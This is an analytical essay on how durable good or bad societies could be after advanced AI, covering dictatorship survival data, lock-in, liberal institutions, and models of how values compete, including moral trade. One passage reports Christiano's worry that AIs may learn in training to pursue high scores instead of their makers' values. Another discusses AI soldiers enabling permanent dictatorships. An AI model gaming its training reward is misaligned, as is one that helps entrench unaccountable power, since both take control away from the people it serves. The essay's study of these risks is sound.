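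These figures imply that Caplan sees at most about a 20% chance of the number of countries falling to one, because 20% of 25% is already 5%. They are personal judgements, and they provide little evidence about whether such a regime could last a million years. The most useful part is the 250-fold gap between his estimates for a world with as many countries as today and a world with one. If he is roughly right, a bad society's durability depends heavily on whether other countries exist.

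### How long dictators and their regimes last

Caplan also gave Stalin an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018 if he had never aged, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. That implies a risk of losing power of only about 0.3% a year over 65 years. Sandberg used databases of political leaders to work out how age affects the chance of losing power, then removed that effect. He estimated that the average dictator would gain only four years without ageing. Since authoritarian leaders now last about 12 years on average, ageless ones would last about 16, which implies a much higher risk of about 6% a year.

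Stalin was not an average dictator, however. Sandberg found that the risk is highest just after dictators take power, falls as they eliminate their rivals, and slowly rises again later, partly because of ageing. Most dictators fall to the people around them, but Stalin had survived those people for decades. So Caplan could be too confident about Stalin and still be right that an established dictator would gain far more than four years.

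Rare, very long dictatorships may also matter more to the expected value of the future than the average length of a dictatorship. Sandberg's result only partly reassured one participant in the online discussion of *Against immortality*, who thought that perhaps 2% of dictators could keep an unbreakable hold on a country for a thousand years or more. Historical data could not easily reveal this, since all past dictators aged. If 98% of ageless dictators ruled for 16 years and 2% ruled for a thousand, the average would be about 36 years, and the 2% would account for more than half of it. A country that replaced each 16-year dictator with another dictator would get a thousand-year one after about 800 years on average.

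A dictator's death rarely ends the regime, meaning the ruling group and its rules for governing. *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016), by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, examines all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012.

| How the leader left | Regime intact the next year | Regime intact five years later |
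|---|---|---|
| Natural death in office | 87% | 76% |
| Coup, revolt, term limit or other exit | 43% | 32% |

The gap exists partly because coups and revolts happen to regimes that are already in trouble. A leader who dies in office leaves behind officials who chose to support that leader and want to keep their privileges. Dictatorships without a strong party or military were more likely to collapse when the leader died (22% did, compared with 6% of the others), but most still survived.

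These results do not refute Caplan, because he asks a different question. By Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's definition, a regime can survive while its policies change enormously, as China's did under Deng. The later *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) gives him some support. It covers 123 authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, that held power at some time between 1992 and 2019. Repression tended to ease in the five years after a leader left, especially if the leader had ruled for 20 years or more. Some of this easing may be a return to normal, because repression usually increases towards the end of a long reign.

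In the year after a dictator's rule of at least 20 years ended, the same regime survived in 45% of cases, a new autocracy replaced it in 31%, and democracy followed in 24%. When the dictator had ruled for less than 20 years, democracy followed in 48% of cases. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that long-serving dictators weaken the institutions and independent groups that a democracy would need. A long dictatorship can therefore both delay the next society and make it worse.

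The durability of autocracy also depends on whether a change from one autocracy to another counts as an end to it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, recorded 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and noted that changes from one autocracy to another make up about half of all regime changes. If an autocratic regime has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, and half of these breakdowns lead to another autocracy, each regime lasts 20 years on average but the country stays autocratic for 40 years.

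Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, compiled the longest record, with more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016. Even if all 197 had existed throughout, the average regime would have lasted less than 24 years. Djuve and colleagues use a low threshold for regime change, so over the same history they count 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues count 487, and their exit rates are nearly twice as high. For example, Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

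Neither democracy nor dictatorship is clearly more durable in their data. Regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features broke down significantly more often than full democracies or autocracies. Breakdown was also less common where incomes were high and growth was fast. A post-AI society would probably be rich, but wealth might stabilise good and bad societies alike. The fragility of mixed regimes also suggests that a bad society that reforms gradually would pass through a period in which it could easily slip back.

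### Whether the record applies after AI

Of the leaders with at least 20 years in power that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied, 31% died in office, 24% lost power to revolts and 10% lost it to coups. If AI and medicine eliminated these three causes and left the rest unchanged, the yearly risk of losing power would fall to 35% of its old level, and such leaders would stay in power about 2.9 times as long. By comparison, lowering an exit rate from 5% a year to one in a million a year would require preventing 49,999 of every 50,000 exits.

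The historical record is a poor guide to societies that last a million years. Historians can list the common causes that have ended past societies, but AI may well prevent these. A society's lifespan would then depend almost entirely on rare causes, such as a secure ruler's change of heart or a mistake that all of the society's AIs share. Nobody has data on these causes because they have hardly ever had time to operate.

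The record of how past regimes ended suggests that AI could make either good or bad societies more durable, depending on whose orders it follows. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes most often ended through coups and through changes made by the people already in power, such as a president abolishing elections. AI police and soldiers that obeyed the law could prevent both, which would make democracies much more durable. If they instead obeyed whoever held office, a president could abolish elections without the cooperation of human officers, and the resulting dictatorship would be at little risk from revolts or coups.

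Having no outside rivals hurts good societies more than bad ones. Nobody could invade a good world government, but it couldn't compare its policies with other countries', and its citizens would have nowhere to go if it turned bad. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the status quo does. Caplan answered that the democratic government would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian itself, with no free countries left to act as a safety valve.

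### Fixing only the procedures for change

One possible remedy is to make permanent only the procedures by which a society changes, such as elections and free debate. Goldstein and Salib cite a view of democracy as a "meta-institution", a set of institutions for changing other institutions. Voters would only have to notice when things were going badly and vote out the people in charge, without knowing the best policy in advance. *AGI and Lock-in* likewise suggests that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run.

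The procedures would have to be extremely secure. A society that held an election every four years for a million years would hold 250,000 elections. To have a 90% chance that none of them led to the abolition of elections, it would have to keep the risk at each one below about 1 in 2.4 million. Ordinary constitutions are unlikely to be that safe, so the society would probably need AI guardians with the power to overrule a majority that wanted to end democracy. Any error in the protected rules would then become permanent too. For example, if the rules wrongly denied some kinds of digital mind a vote, the guardians would defend that exclusion.

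Good procedures also do not guarantee good policies. In the earlier model of alternating good and bad periods, two societies with equally durable procedures can have very different shares of good years, depending on how quickly they correct their mistakes. If a society goes a thousand years on average before making a terrible mistake and then takes a century to correct it, about 91% of its years are good. If the victims have no vote and the correction takes 10,000 years, only about 9% are good.

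### Whether liberal institutions can last by liberal means

*Liberalism Forever* defends markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, including a future with widespread AI and space settlement. Goldstein and Salib do not estimate how long these institutions would last. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who predicted that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. Liberal societies instead developed the welfare state, which nobody could have planned in detail. This is good evidence that such societies can adapt to upheaval, but it covers only about two centuries, and many democracies collapsed during that time.

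They object that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution with no military or economic rivals, which has never existed. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist partly to stop anyone from gaining so much power, and they doubt that people who enjoy these protections would agree to give them up. This is a strong reply to the idea that liberal countries would voluntarily found a permanent world government, but a weaker one to the possibility of lock-in within one country, which MacAskill thinks AI would allow even without global dominance. A world of many powers could also contain durable dictatorships.

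Goldstein and Salib worry that some proposals for protecting the future sound liberal but would require illiberal methods. One is "viatopia", MacAskill's term for a society on course for an expected value of at least half that of a best feasible future. In their example, a small, well-meaning group could seize power, which would have a 20% chance of creating a future worth 50% of the best possible, while preserving democracy would reliably achieve 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it is the only option with any chance of reaching the 50% target. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that MacAskill's own proposals include guarding against coups, so the example is an objection to using a threshold and doesn't show that he would support the group.

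They raise a similar concern about the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. Taking two centuries to prepare for changes on that scale would first require preventing the growth, perhaps by banning space settlement or AI development.

Goldstein and Salib's own proposal faces the same difficulty once AIs can vote. An AI population that started at a million and doubled every year would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 years. Whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters and win every election. Goldstein and Salib therefore consider denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a particular person, capping AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast they can reproduce. They think many of these rules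 would need constitutional protection so that an ordinary majority could not change them.

Another of their options is to require that new AIs have basic liberal values. This would make democracy safer, but it is also a mild form of something MacAskill fears, that dictators could design subjects to approve of the regime. The two are still quite different if the AIs remain free to criticise the government, vote it out and reconsider the values they started with. But the more freedom they have, the less their initial values can guarantee that liberalism will last.

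## Whether people's motives favour good outcomes

A society protected by loyal AI could last a very long time, so the value of the future depends heavily on what kinds of society people will want to build. Optimists point out that most people want good lives for themselves and their families, that many also care about strangers, and that very few want misery for its own sake.

Facts like these might show that the future will be worth more than 0, on the scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. It is much harder to show that the future will be near-best, meaning at least 0.9. If people put 2% of all resources to the best possible use and the other 98% did neither good nor harm, the future would be worth 0.02 on a linear view, which is far better than extinction but far below near-best.

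### The asymmetry of intentions

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares "eutopia", the best possible future, with "anti-eutopia", the worst. He thinks anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good, but also much less likely. He thinks it is less likely because people often pursue good things for their own sake, while most harm is a by-product of pursuing something else. For example, factories pollute rivers in the course of making goods that customers want. A civilisation that could get whatever it wanted would therefore be more likely to aim for happiness than for suffering.

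Suppose the asymmetry makes eutopia 100 times as likely as anti-eutopia, and a year of anti-eutopia is ten times as bad as a year of eutopia is good. The expected value is then positive if anti-eutopia lasts less than ten times as long as eutopia. This wide margin would disappear if only anti-eutopia could become permanent.

Most futures would probably be neither of these, because most people are not trying to make the universe as good or as bad as possible. Suppose people devote 1% of resources to doing good, worth +1 per unit, and 0.01% to doing harm, worth −10 per unit, for a total of +0.009. If the other 98.99% goes to ordinary aims whose side effects average −0.0091 per unit, the overall total is about zero. MacAskill's conclusion therefore depends on side effects being much weaker per unit of resources than deliberate efforts. They may well be, since nobody designs a side effect to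 be as intense as possible, but they also involve far more resources.

Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, gives several reasons why good intentions might not produce good results. Governments and companies develop incentives that differ from what their members want. A small gap between what people intend and what is actually good could become enormous once a civilisation optimises hard for what people intend. Anthis grants that the greatest sources of suffering today, factory farming and nature, are arguably unintended, which he thinks partly supports MacAskill. But he adds that people could do something about both and mostly choose not to.

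Deliberate harm is also more common than the asymmetry might suggest. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion and the Second World War. Many of the perpetrators believed they were building a better world, so they did not want harm for its own sake. This is consistent with MacAskill's claim about ultimate aims, but the claim offers little reassurance if people are willing to kill millions to create what they think is paradise.

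Some people want others to suffer or submit. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* notes that many past societies admired conquest, and that conquerors proved their dominance by forcing people to do things they hated. The same post argues that society today follows a mixture of many people's values, which is more moderate and more reliably benevolent than the values of one person picked at random. AI could change this by letting a single person take control. If 1% of people are malevolent, and each is ten times as likely to seize power as someone who isn't, a lone ruler would have about a 9% chance of being malevolent.

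Another objection is that today's intentions are weak evidence of what people will want in a million years, especially if they can redesign their own minds. People who made themselves less anxious might become more impulsive as a side effect, and these more impulsive people would choose the next change. If each round of changes had a 99% chance of preserving people's concern for strangers, that concern would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

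This objection supports agnosticism about future motives, but that does not make the expected value zero. If eutopia and anti-eutopia are equally likely and equally durable, and anti-eutopia is several times worse than eutopia is good, the expected value is negative. The objection is weaker if lock-in happens soon, because the decision-makers would then have minds much like ours.

The asymmetry makes it reasonable to expect the future to be better than nothing, at least while power is widely shared. It gives much less reason to expect a near-best future, because people can sincerely want good things and still be wrong about which are best.

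### Selection for patience

Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that altruistic values would become more influential over time. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, reconstructs the argument as three premises:

1. Each generation creates the next and is guided by its own values in doing so, which gives the people who care most about the future the most influence over it.
2. On the whole, those people's values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, as he would judge them.
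3. If such people have the most influence and share Christiano's values, the future will be good by his standards.

Patient people are likely to gain influence because they give up more now to have it later. Patient investors save more and end up richer. Parents who care about the distant future may have more children, and patient political movements may prefer shaping institutions to winning the next election. Selfishness gives no special advantage in gaining influence, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources and fend off rivals as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves.

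According to Christiano, people pass on their values too unreliably for this to have happened already. Children form their own opinions, and a charitable foundation gradually takes on the views of the staff it hires. If people could choose the values of the AIs that succeeded them, selection could act on those values directly. But Christiano has recently worried that AIs may learn in training to pursue high scores. Such AIs would not carry forward their makers' values, however patient the makers were.

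Selection might also be slow. Suppose patient altruists own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 1%. They would need about 230 years to own half.

Patience and altruism are also distinct. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that someone can be perfectly patient about their own interests or a misguided ideology. A king who wants people to maintain his statue for a million years cares a great deal about the far future. Some altruists care mostly about people alive today, and Anthis notes that they may therefore neglect the future. Crawford thinks Christiano's claim about influence is much more plausible for people who care about the long term than for altruists in general, and words the premise accordingly.

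Christiano trusts patient people because he thinks their long-term preferences probably resemble the moral views people state today, and that those views would largely agree after reflection and bargaining. He guessed that a future based on a mixture of these views would be perhaps ten times worse than one based on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. Even by his own estimate, the argument supports a future worth roughly a tenth of what he would consider ideal, which is well short of near-best.

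Crawford also doubts that the future would be good even if people with the right values controlled it. They might fail to give AI those values, or they might succeed and later realise that they would have rejected the values if they had thought more first. They might also have a disastrous conflict with aliens.

### A model of competing values

Crawford tests the argument with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the mix of types in a population changes. If x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads and f̄ is the average rate for the whole population, then

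dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A group's share of the population grows whenever the group spreads faster than average. The equation treats having children and winning converts as equivalent ways to spread.

In Crawford's simplest case, patient altruists who share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread 10% faster than everyone else. Their share approaches 100% in the long run, as it would with any lasting advantage. Crawford says they reach 5% within seven steps, but the equation gives about 17 steps, and about 46 to reach half. He doesn't specify how long a step is, so 46 steps could take 46 years, or 460 if the altruists gain their 10% advantage only once a decade.

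He then adds a group of fanatics, who also care about the far future but have terrible plans for it. The altruists again start at 1% and now spread at a rate of 1.5. The fanatics start at only 0.2% but spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. Solving the equation with these settings gives the following shares:

| Step | Patient altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
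| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

The altruists gain share at first because nearly everyone around them spreads more slowly. As the fanatics multiply, they raise the average rate of spread, and once it reaches 1.5 the altruists' share stops growing. This happens between steps 8 and 9, when the altruists make up just over 20% of the population and the fanatics about half.

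Crawford doesn't expect any one fanatical group to spread faster than the altruists forever. In another example, ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% of the population each and the altruists with 5%. At every step, one fanatical group spreads at a rate of 2, faster than the altruists' steady 1.5, while the other nine spread at 0.8. The fanatical groups take turns spreading fastest, so each averages only 0.92. After one full round of ten steps, the altruists make up about 95% of the population. Steady growth can therefore beat a series of temporary surges by rival groups, provided that none of those groups wins permanent power while it is ahead.

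Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic. Crawford grants that impartial concern for others appeals to many people in peaceful and prosperous times, and that altruists may currently be better at using new technology. But fanatical movements have spread very quickly when people were frightened and wanted a strong group identity, as Nazism did in the 1930s. A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Altruists may gain power by reasoning well and cooperating with others, while fanatics may seize it and silence their critics.

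Crawford rules out lock-in for most of the paper, and this is the model's most important omission for the durability of societies. If lock-in ends the competition early, the groups' shares at that moment matter more than their long-run growth rates. In the case without fanatics, lock-in after 50 years would leave altruists with 60% of the population if each step is a year, but only 1.6% if each step is a decade. In the case with fanatics, lock-in at step 5 would leave altruists and fanatics about equal in number, while lock-in at step 10 would leave four fanatics for every altruist.

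Altruists could try to secure their values while they are still ahead. Crawford doubts that they would act first, because they are more aware than others that a drastic step could go badly wrong and that their own moral views might be mistaken. People who care only about the near term can be less cautious. A politician who reshapes a country's institutions for personal advantage may affect the distant future without thinking about it. The people most willing to do something irreversible could therefore have more influence than the most patient people.

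Selection for patience therefore gives more reason for optimism if the world stays open to competition for centuries than if it locks in soon after AGI. If a lock-in preserved each group's share of resources, altruists with 1.6% could still make the future good on balance, provided that others did little harm with the rest.

### Whether wealth would make people more altruistic

Wealth could give altruism more weight without changing anyone's values. There is a limit to how much food, housing and entertainment one person can enjoy, but no obvious limit to how many other people one could help. *Beyond Existential Risk* expresses this with a quasilinear utility function,

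U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra dollar spent on oneself adds less than the one before, while each extra dollar spent on moral aims adds about the same amount.

For example, let f(x) be the square root of x and let each dollar of moral spending add 0.025. The next dollar spent on oneself is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400, so a person with these preferences keeps the first $400 and gives away the rest. That is 20% of a $500 budget, 96% of a $10,000 budget and 99.96% of a $1 million budget. Someone who cares a tenth as much about moral aims keeps $40,000 but still gives away 96% of $1 million. If AI makes people millions of times richer, even those with only a faint wish to do good could end up spending nearly all their money on it.

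Today's billionaires give away a small share of what their wealth could earn. *Convergence and Compromise* puts their combined wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Within rich countries, wealthier people do not seem to give a larger share than others and may give a smaller one. This is only weak evidence about how people who own galaxies would behave, since a billionaire may still have personal wants that more money would satisfy.

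Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* observes that people rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities are far more effective than they had thought. They seem to set aside a fixed share for moral aims, whatever the price of doing good. If that share stayed at 6%, people would still spend 94% of their income on other things even if they became a billion times richer.

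Even if the quasilinear theory is right, it implies only that people spend extra money on whatever they never get enough of, which need not be moral. Some people might want as many years of bliss, or as many happy copies of themselves, as possible. In one example from *Moral public goods are a big deal*, ten billion people have $10,000 each and care a little about a shared moral good, but each values a dollar spent on simulations of themselves five billion times as much as a dollar spent on that good. They each spend $400 on basic comforts, $9,600 on simulations and nothing on the shared good. Each would gain if everybody paid for the shared good instead, but would gain even more by letting the others pay, so without taxes or a binding agreement nobody pays.

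Competition for status could also absorb any amount of money. If a thousand people each want to be the richest person alive, at least 999 of them will always want more. David Althaus suggests in an EA Forum comment that such zero-sum contests could become more common as scarcity declines. Rivals who compete by building ever larger monuments waste resources that could have done good, and if they compete over how many beings they can dominate, extra wealth makes the future worse.

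People may also have mistaken ideals. Those who sincerely want to do good with their galaxies might fill them with temples to a god who doesn't exist, or leave them empty as nature reserves. Some shared moral goals, such as punishing wrongdoers far too severely, could even be harmful. *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that such harmful goals will be the exception, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

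Self-interest could do a lot of good by itself, because rich people with excellent advice would probably arrange very pleasant lives for themselves. But they would have no selfish reason to create the best possible lives for anyone else, and their self-interest would do little for beings too weak to protect themselves. Wealth therefore makes the future more likely to be better than nothing, as long as few people want to dominate others. It would lead to a near-best future only if the desires that wealth never fully satisfies were also the right ones. If people spent half of all resources on moral aims, and a tenth of that went to the best uses, those uses would give the future only 5% of its potential value.

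### How far past progress can be extrapolated

Optimists have some historical evidence that does not depend on a theory of motives. Violence, oppression, disease and poverty have declined greatly since the Enlightenment. Most countries have abolished slavery, women have gained many rights, and even dictatorships now usually pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. Anthis accepts that nobody fully understands what caused this progress, but thinks this uncertainty makes the overall trend more useful as evidence, since the alternative is to rely on abstract arguments.

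Past progress is weaker evidence about the distant future than about the next century. Suppose progress has a fixed but unknown chance of continuing each century, and that before looking at history we considered every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After three centuries of progress, the chance of a fourth is 4/5. The chance of progress in all of the next 10,000 centuries, including the fourth, is 4/10,004, or about 0.04%. If lock-in comes within a century, however, optimists need the trend to continue only until then, so they can reasonably put more weight on it.

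They would still have to show that the changes were improvements. MacAskill points out that people today learned their values from the same history they are judging, so their preference for the result is unsurprising. He compares this to watching a sunset from a beach, where the line of reflected light seems to point straight at each person. Modern morality would have appalled many people from earlier centuries.

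Whether a change is good also depends on the moral theory. Many people see smaller families as progress, but someone who thinks that more happy lives make the world better might see a huge loss. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people. Trends in happiness are also hard to interpret. Anthis cites the General Social Survey, in which Americans' reported happiness has barely changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though the country has become much richer.

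How far the trend will continue depends on what caused it. MacAskill suggests that liberal values may have spread by historical accident. If China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be less individualistic or more authoritarian. Liberal values may also have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, or because countries that traded with each other had reasons to adopt similar norms. Anthis similarly notes that extending rights to more people gave employers more workers. That incentive would vanish once AI could do all the work.

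The world may not even be converging on liberal values. MacAskill cites a study by Jackson and Medvedev, which he has not checked in detail, that found a growing gap in values between Western countries and the rest of the world over the past 40 years. Acceptance of divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia rose in the West but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia.

Much past progress also came from people who demanded better treatment through strikes, protests and persuasion. Chickens can't do this, and neither could a digital mind designed never to complain. If most future beings are like this, the abolition of slavery is a poor guide to how their rulers would treat them. Past progress is therefore some evidence that life will be better than nothing for beings who can speak up for themselves. It is little evidence that the future will be near-best, since that would require people to get many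 unfamiliar moral questions right without hearing from those with the most to lose.

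## Whether moral reflection and bargaining lead to good outcomes

People who start with mistaken values might correct them after more thought. They might also strike deals that give those with better values most of what they want. If either process works reliably, a society could begin badly, become near-best and stay that way. The motives people have today would then matter much less.

### The basin of attraction

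Bostrom has suggested that many good enough civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track", or get ever closer to the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes him to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. It compares the idea to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Similarly, civilisations above some ethical threshold would move towards the best future, while the rest would drift towards a nearly worthless one.

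Such a pull would greatly raise the value of the future. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 60% chance of starting above the threshold, and that civilisations starting below it end up worthless. If the pull brings those above the threshold to a value of 0.9, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If they instead keep their starting value, which averages 0.1, the expected value is only 0.06.

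*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, sets out three requirements for moral reflection to lead society to a good outcome. Most people with power would have to find the right moral view, care enough to act on it, and be able to do so. Caring here means wanting whatever is best, even if that turns out to be unfamiliar. Someone who would keep fighting poverty after learning that another cause mattered more does not meet this condition. If each requirement has a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 12.5%.

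According to *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a surprising number of people think moral reflection would probably lead to a good outcome even if one person ruled the world. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it so as to keep their present aims.

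This doesn't show that most rulers would refuse to learn. But a ruler who keeps reflecting may one day decide to stop, and would then have little reason to start again. Refusing to learn is therefore harder to leave than open-mindedness, so even a small yearly chance of stopping matters a great deal over a long enough period.

### Whether reflection leads to agreement

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having different ultimate goals. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of people's wishes both want to cure diseases. But with enough technology, the first might want to create minds in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wishes left, and the second might see little value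 in that.

Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious practice until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may still move much further apart. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. In a footnote, Forethought models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would then leave people ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing steers people towards the truth, so it illustrates the pessimistic conclusion but isn't evidence for it.

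Advanced AI would let people reflect far more. Each person could run billions of simulations of their own thinking, each covering millions of years, and AI advisers could correct factual and logical errors. Many apparent moral disagreements would probably disappear. But people choose their advisers, and politicians today pick ones who share their outlook and ask them only how to put it into practice. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that more intelligent people would at least know how confident to be in their moral views, the reply was that they might still not act on the right views.

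Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer may suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer see any reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Few people would defer to that wiser self. Hearing its reasons might not help, just as an explanation of online privacy would not have helped a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

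Whether people who did reflect would agree depends partly on whether moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is, there is a single right view to find, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to seem alien, since nothing guarantees that it matches what people already want. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, people may avoid acquiring unwelcome ones, which might explain why some dislike hearing about their duty to give to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, everyone might accept the right view and ignore it, just as some people believe they should give to charity but don't.

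If moral realism is false, morality stays closer to what people want, but people want different things. On one anti-realist view, the best outcome by a person's standards is the one they would prefer after ideal reflection. To prefer the same outcome, even two people who ended up wanting only to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences was best and which kinds of mind produced it most efficiently. They would also need similar ways of resolving conflicts among their own intuitions. If ten such questions matter, and two people have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each, they have only an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten.

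Some readers answered that, after reflecting, they would want other people to get what those people want too. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

If having a good experience tends to make anyone believe that it is good, then humans, aliens and AIs might all be drawn to the same experiences, even while pursuing only their own pleasure. The essay finds this idea plausible enough to take seriously but warns that the best experiences may be available only to minds very unlike ours. It also concludes that agreement among humans alone is less likely than either almost no agreement or broad agreement that includes many aliens and AIs. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to such a narrow target, so something about the world would have to lead them there.

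*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the essay assumes people discover moral truth through reflection. If they instead perceive it through a moral sense that AI lacks, AI advisers could lead them astray.

Agreement might not require most people to reflect. OscarD, a commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, suggested that a few people who seek the truth could influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replied that the most persuasive ideas may not be the right ones. OscarD answered that a steady push towards the truth would still help unless false ideas were systematically more persuasive. This is reasonable, but a slow push works only if society stays open to persuasion for that long.

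### How moral trade works

People who never agree about morality can still bargain. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) examines trades that are possible because the parties hold different moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support.

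The deal can work even if each donor thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then expect the other's $1,000 gift to cancel only half of their own, so the two gifts together would seem as good as $500 for their own side. Both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as it does with their own side's campaigners.

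Groups can also agree to use their resources in a way they all value. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each owns one galaxy. If they fill both galaxies with beings who are blissful and wise, and each group considers this 90% as good as its own ideal, each gets the equivalent of 1.8 galaxies instead of one.

The gains can be much larger when groups want different parts of space. In an example from Forethought, one group wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. Each group's ideal use of all reachable space scores 100. The Milky Way is one of about 20 billion galaxies, so it is worth almost nothing to the utilitarians. In the top row of the table, the groups divide space between the Milky Way and the rest. The other rows show the best deal the utilitarians could get without leaving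 the first group worse off.

| Utilitarians' share of all space before trade | Value of the Milky Way to the first group | Scores without trade (first group, utilitarians) | Scores with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 50, 50 | 90, almost 100 |
| 1% | 90 | 99, 1 | 99, 10 |
| 1% | 99.9 | 99, 1 | 99.9, almost 100 |

In the middle row, the utilitarians can offer 1% of the Milky Way, which is worth 0.9 to the first group. The first group would give up at most 9% of the other galaxies in return. In the bottom row, it cares so little about other galaxies that it would give up all of them for the same offer. A small minority can therefore get nearly everything it wants if the majority hardly values what it gives up.

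Groups could also trade because some are more patient than others or more willing to take risks. AI could make contracts nearly unbreakable and find deals that nobody would notice today. It would help less with what Ord calls counterfactual trust, each side's confidence that the other would not have done its part without the deal. Moral trade can reward bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat hoping others will pay them to stop.

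How long a bargain lasts depends on what each side can still withdraw. Two friends who exchange promises can check on each other every year and end the deal if one cheats. Groups that have divided up distant galaxies can't easily do this, so their bargain might last only if loyal AI enforced it or settled star systems were easy to defend.

### What could block a good bargain

Trade achieves much less when both sides want all the resources. If the first group in the table also valued every galaxy equally, the utilitarians with 1% of space would have nothing special to offer and would probably stay near 1. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two groups that worship different gods may both want temples, but no temple serves both. Either group might find it easy to bargain with environmentalists.

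Moorhouse and MacAskill expect more people to want unlimited resources once they are rich enough to satisfy their other desires. They guess that altruists would be about ten times as common in this group as in the whole population. If 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would make up 1% of the group, and only some of them would hold the right view.

Threats could make bargaining harmful. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whatever Bob decides, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Technology that makes contracts unbreakable could also make her threat more credible.

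Forethought considers a future in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If the rest goes to ideal uses and bads count as much as goods, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. It is worth 0.89 if bads count ten times as much, the top of MacAskill's earlier range, and −0.01 if they count 100 times as much. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people with the right values may be unwilling to make threats and could lose most of their resources to people who are willing.

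Existing laws ban many kinds of extortion, but they don't cover every threat of this sort, and it may be hard to write a law that does. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they have not studied threats closely. There is little public research on the subject, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

They assess how likely trade is to produce a mostly great future on different moral views. The answers depend heavily on whether people carry out threats.

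| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If society prevents threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, bads are subtracted from goods first, and bads don't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
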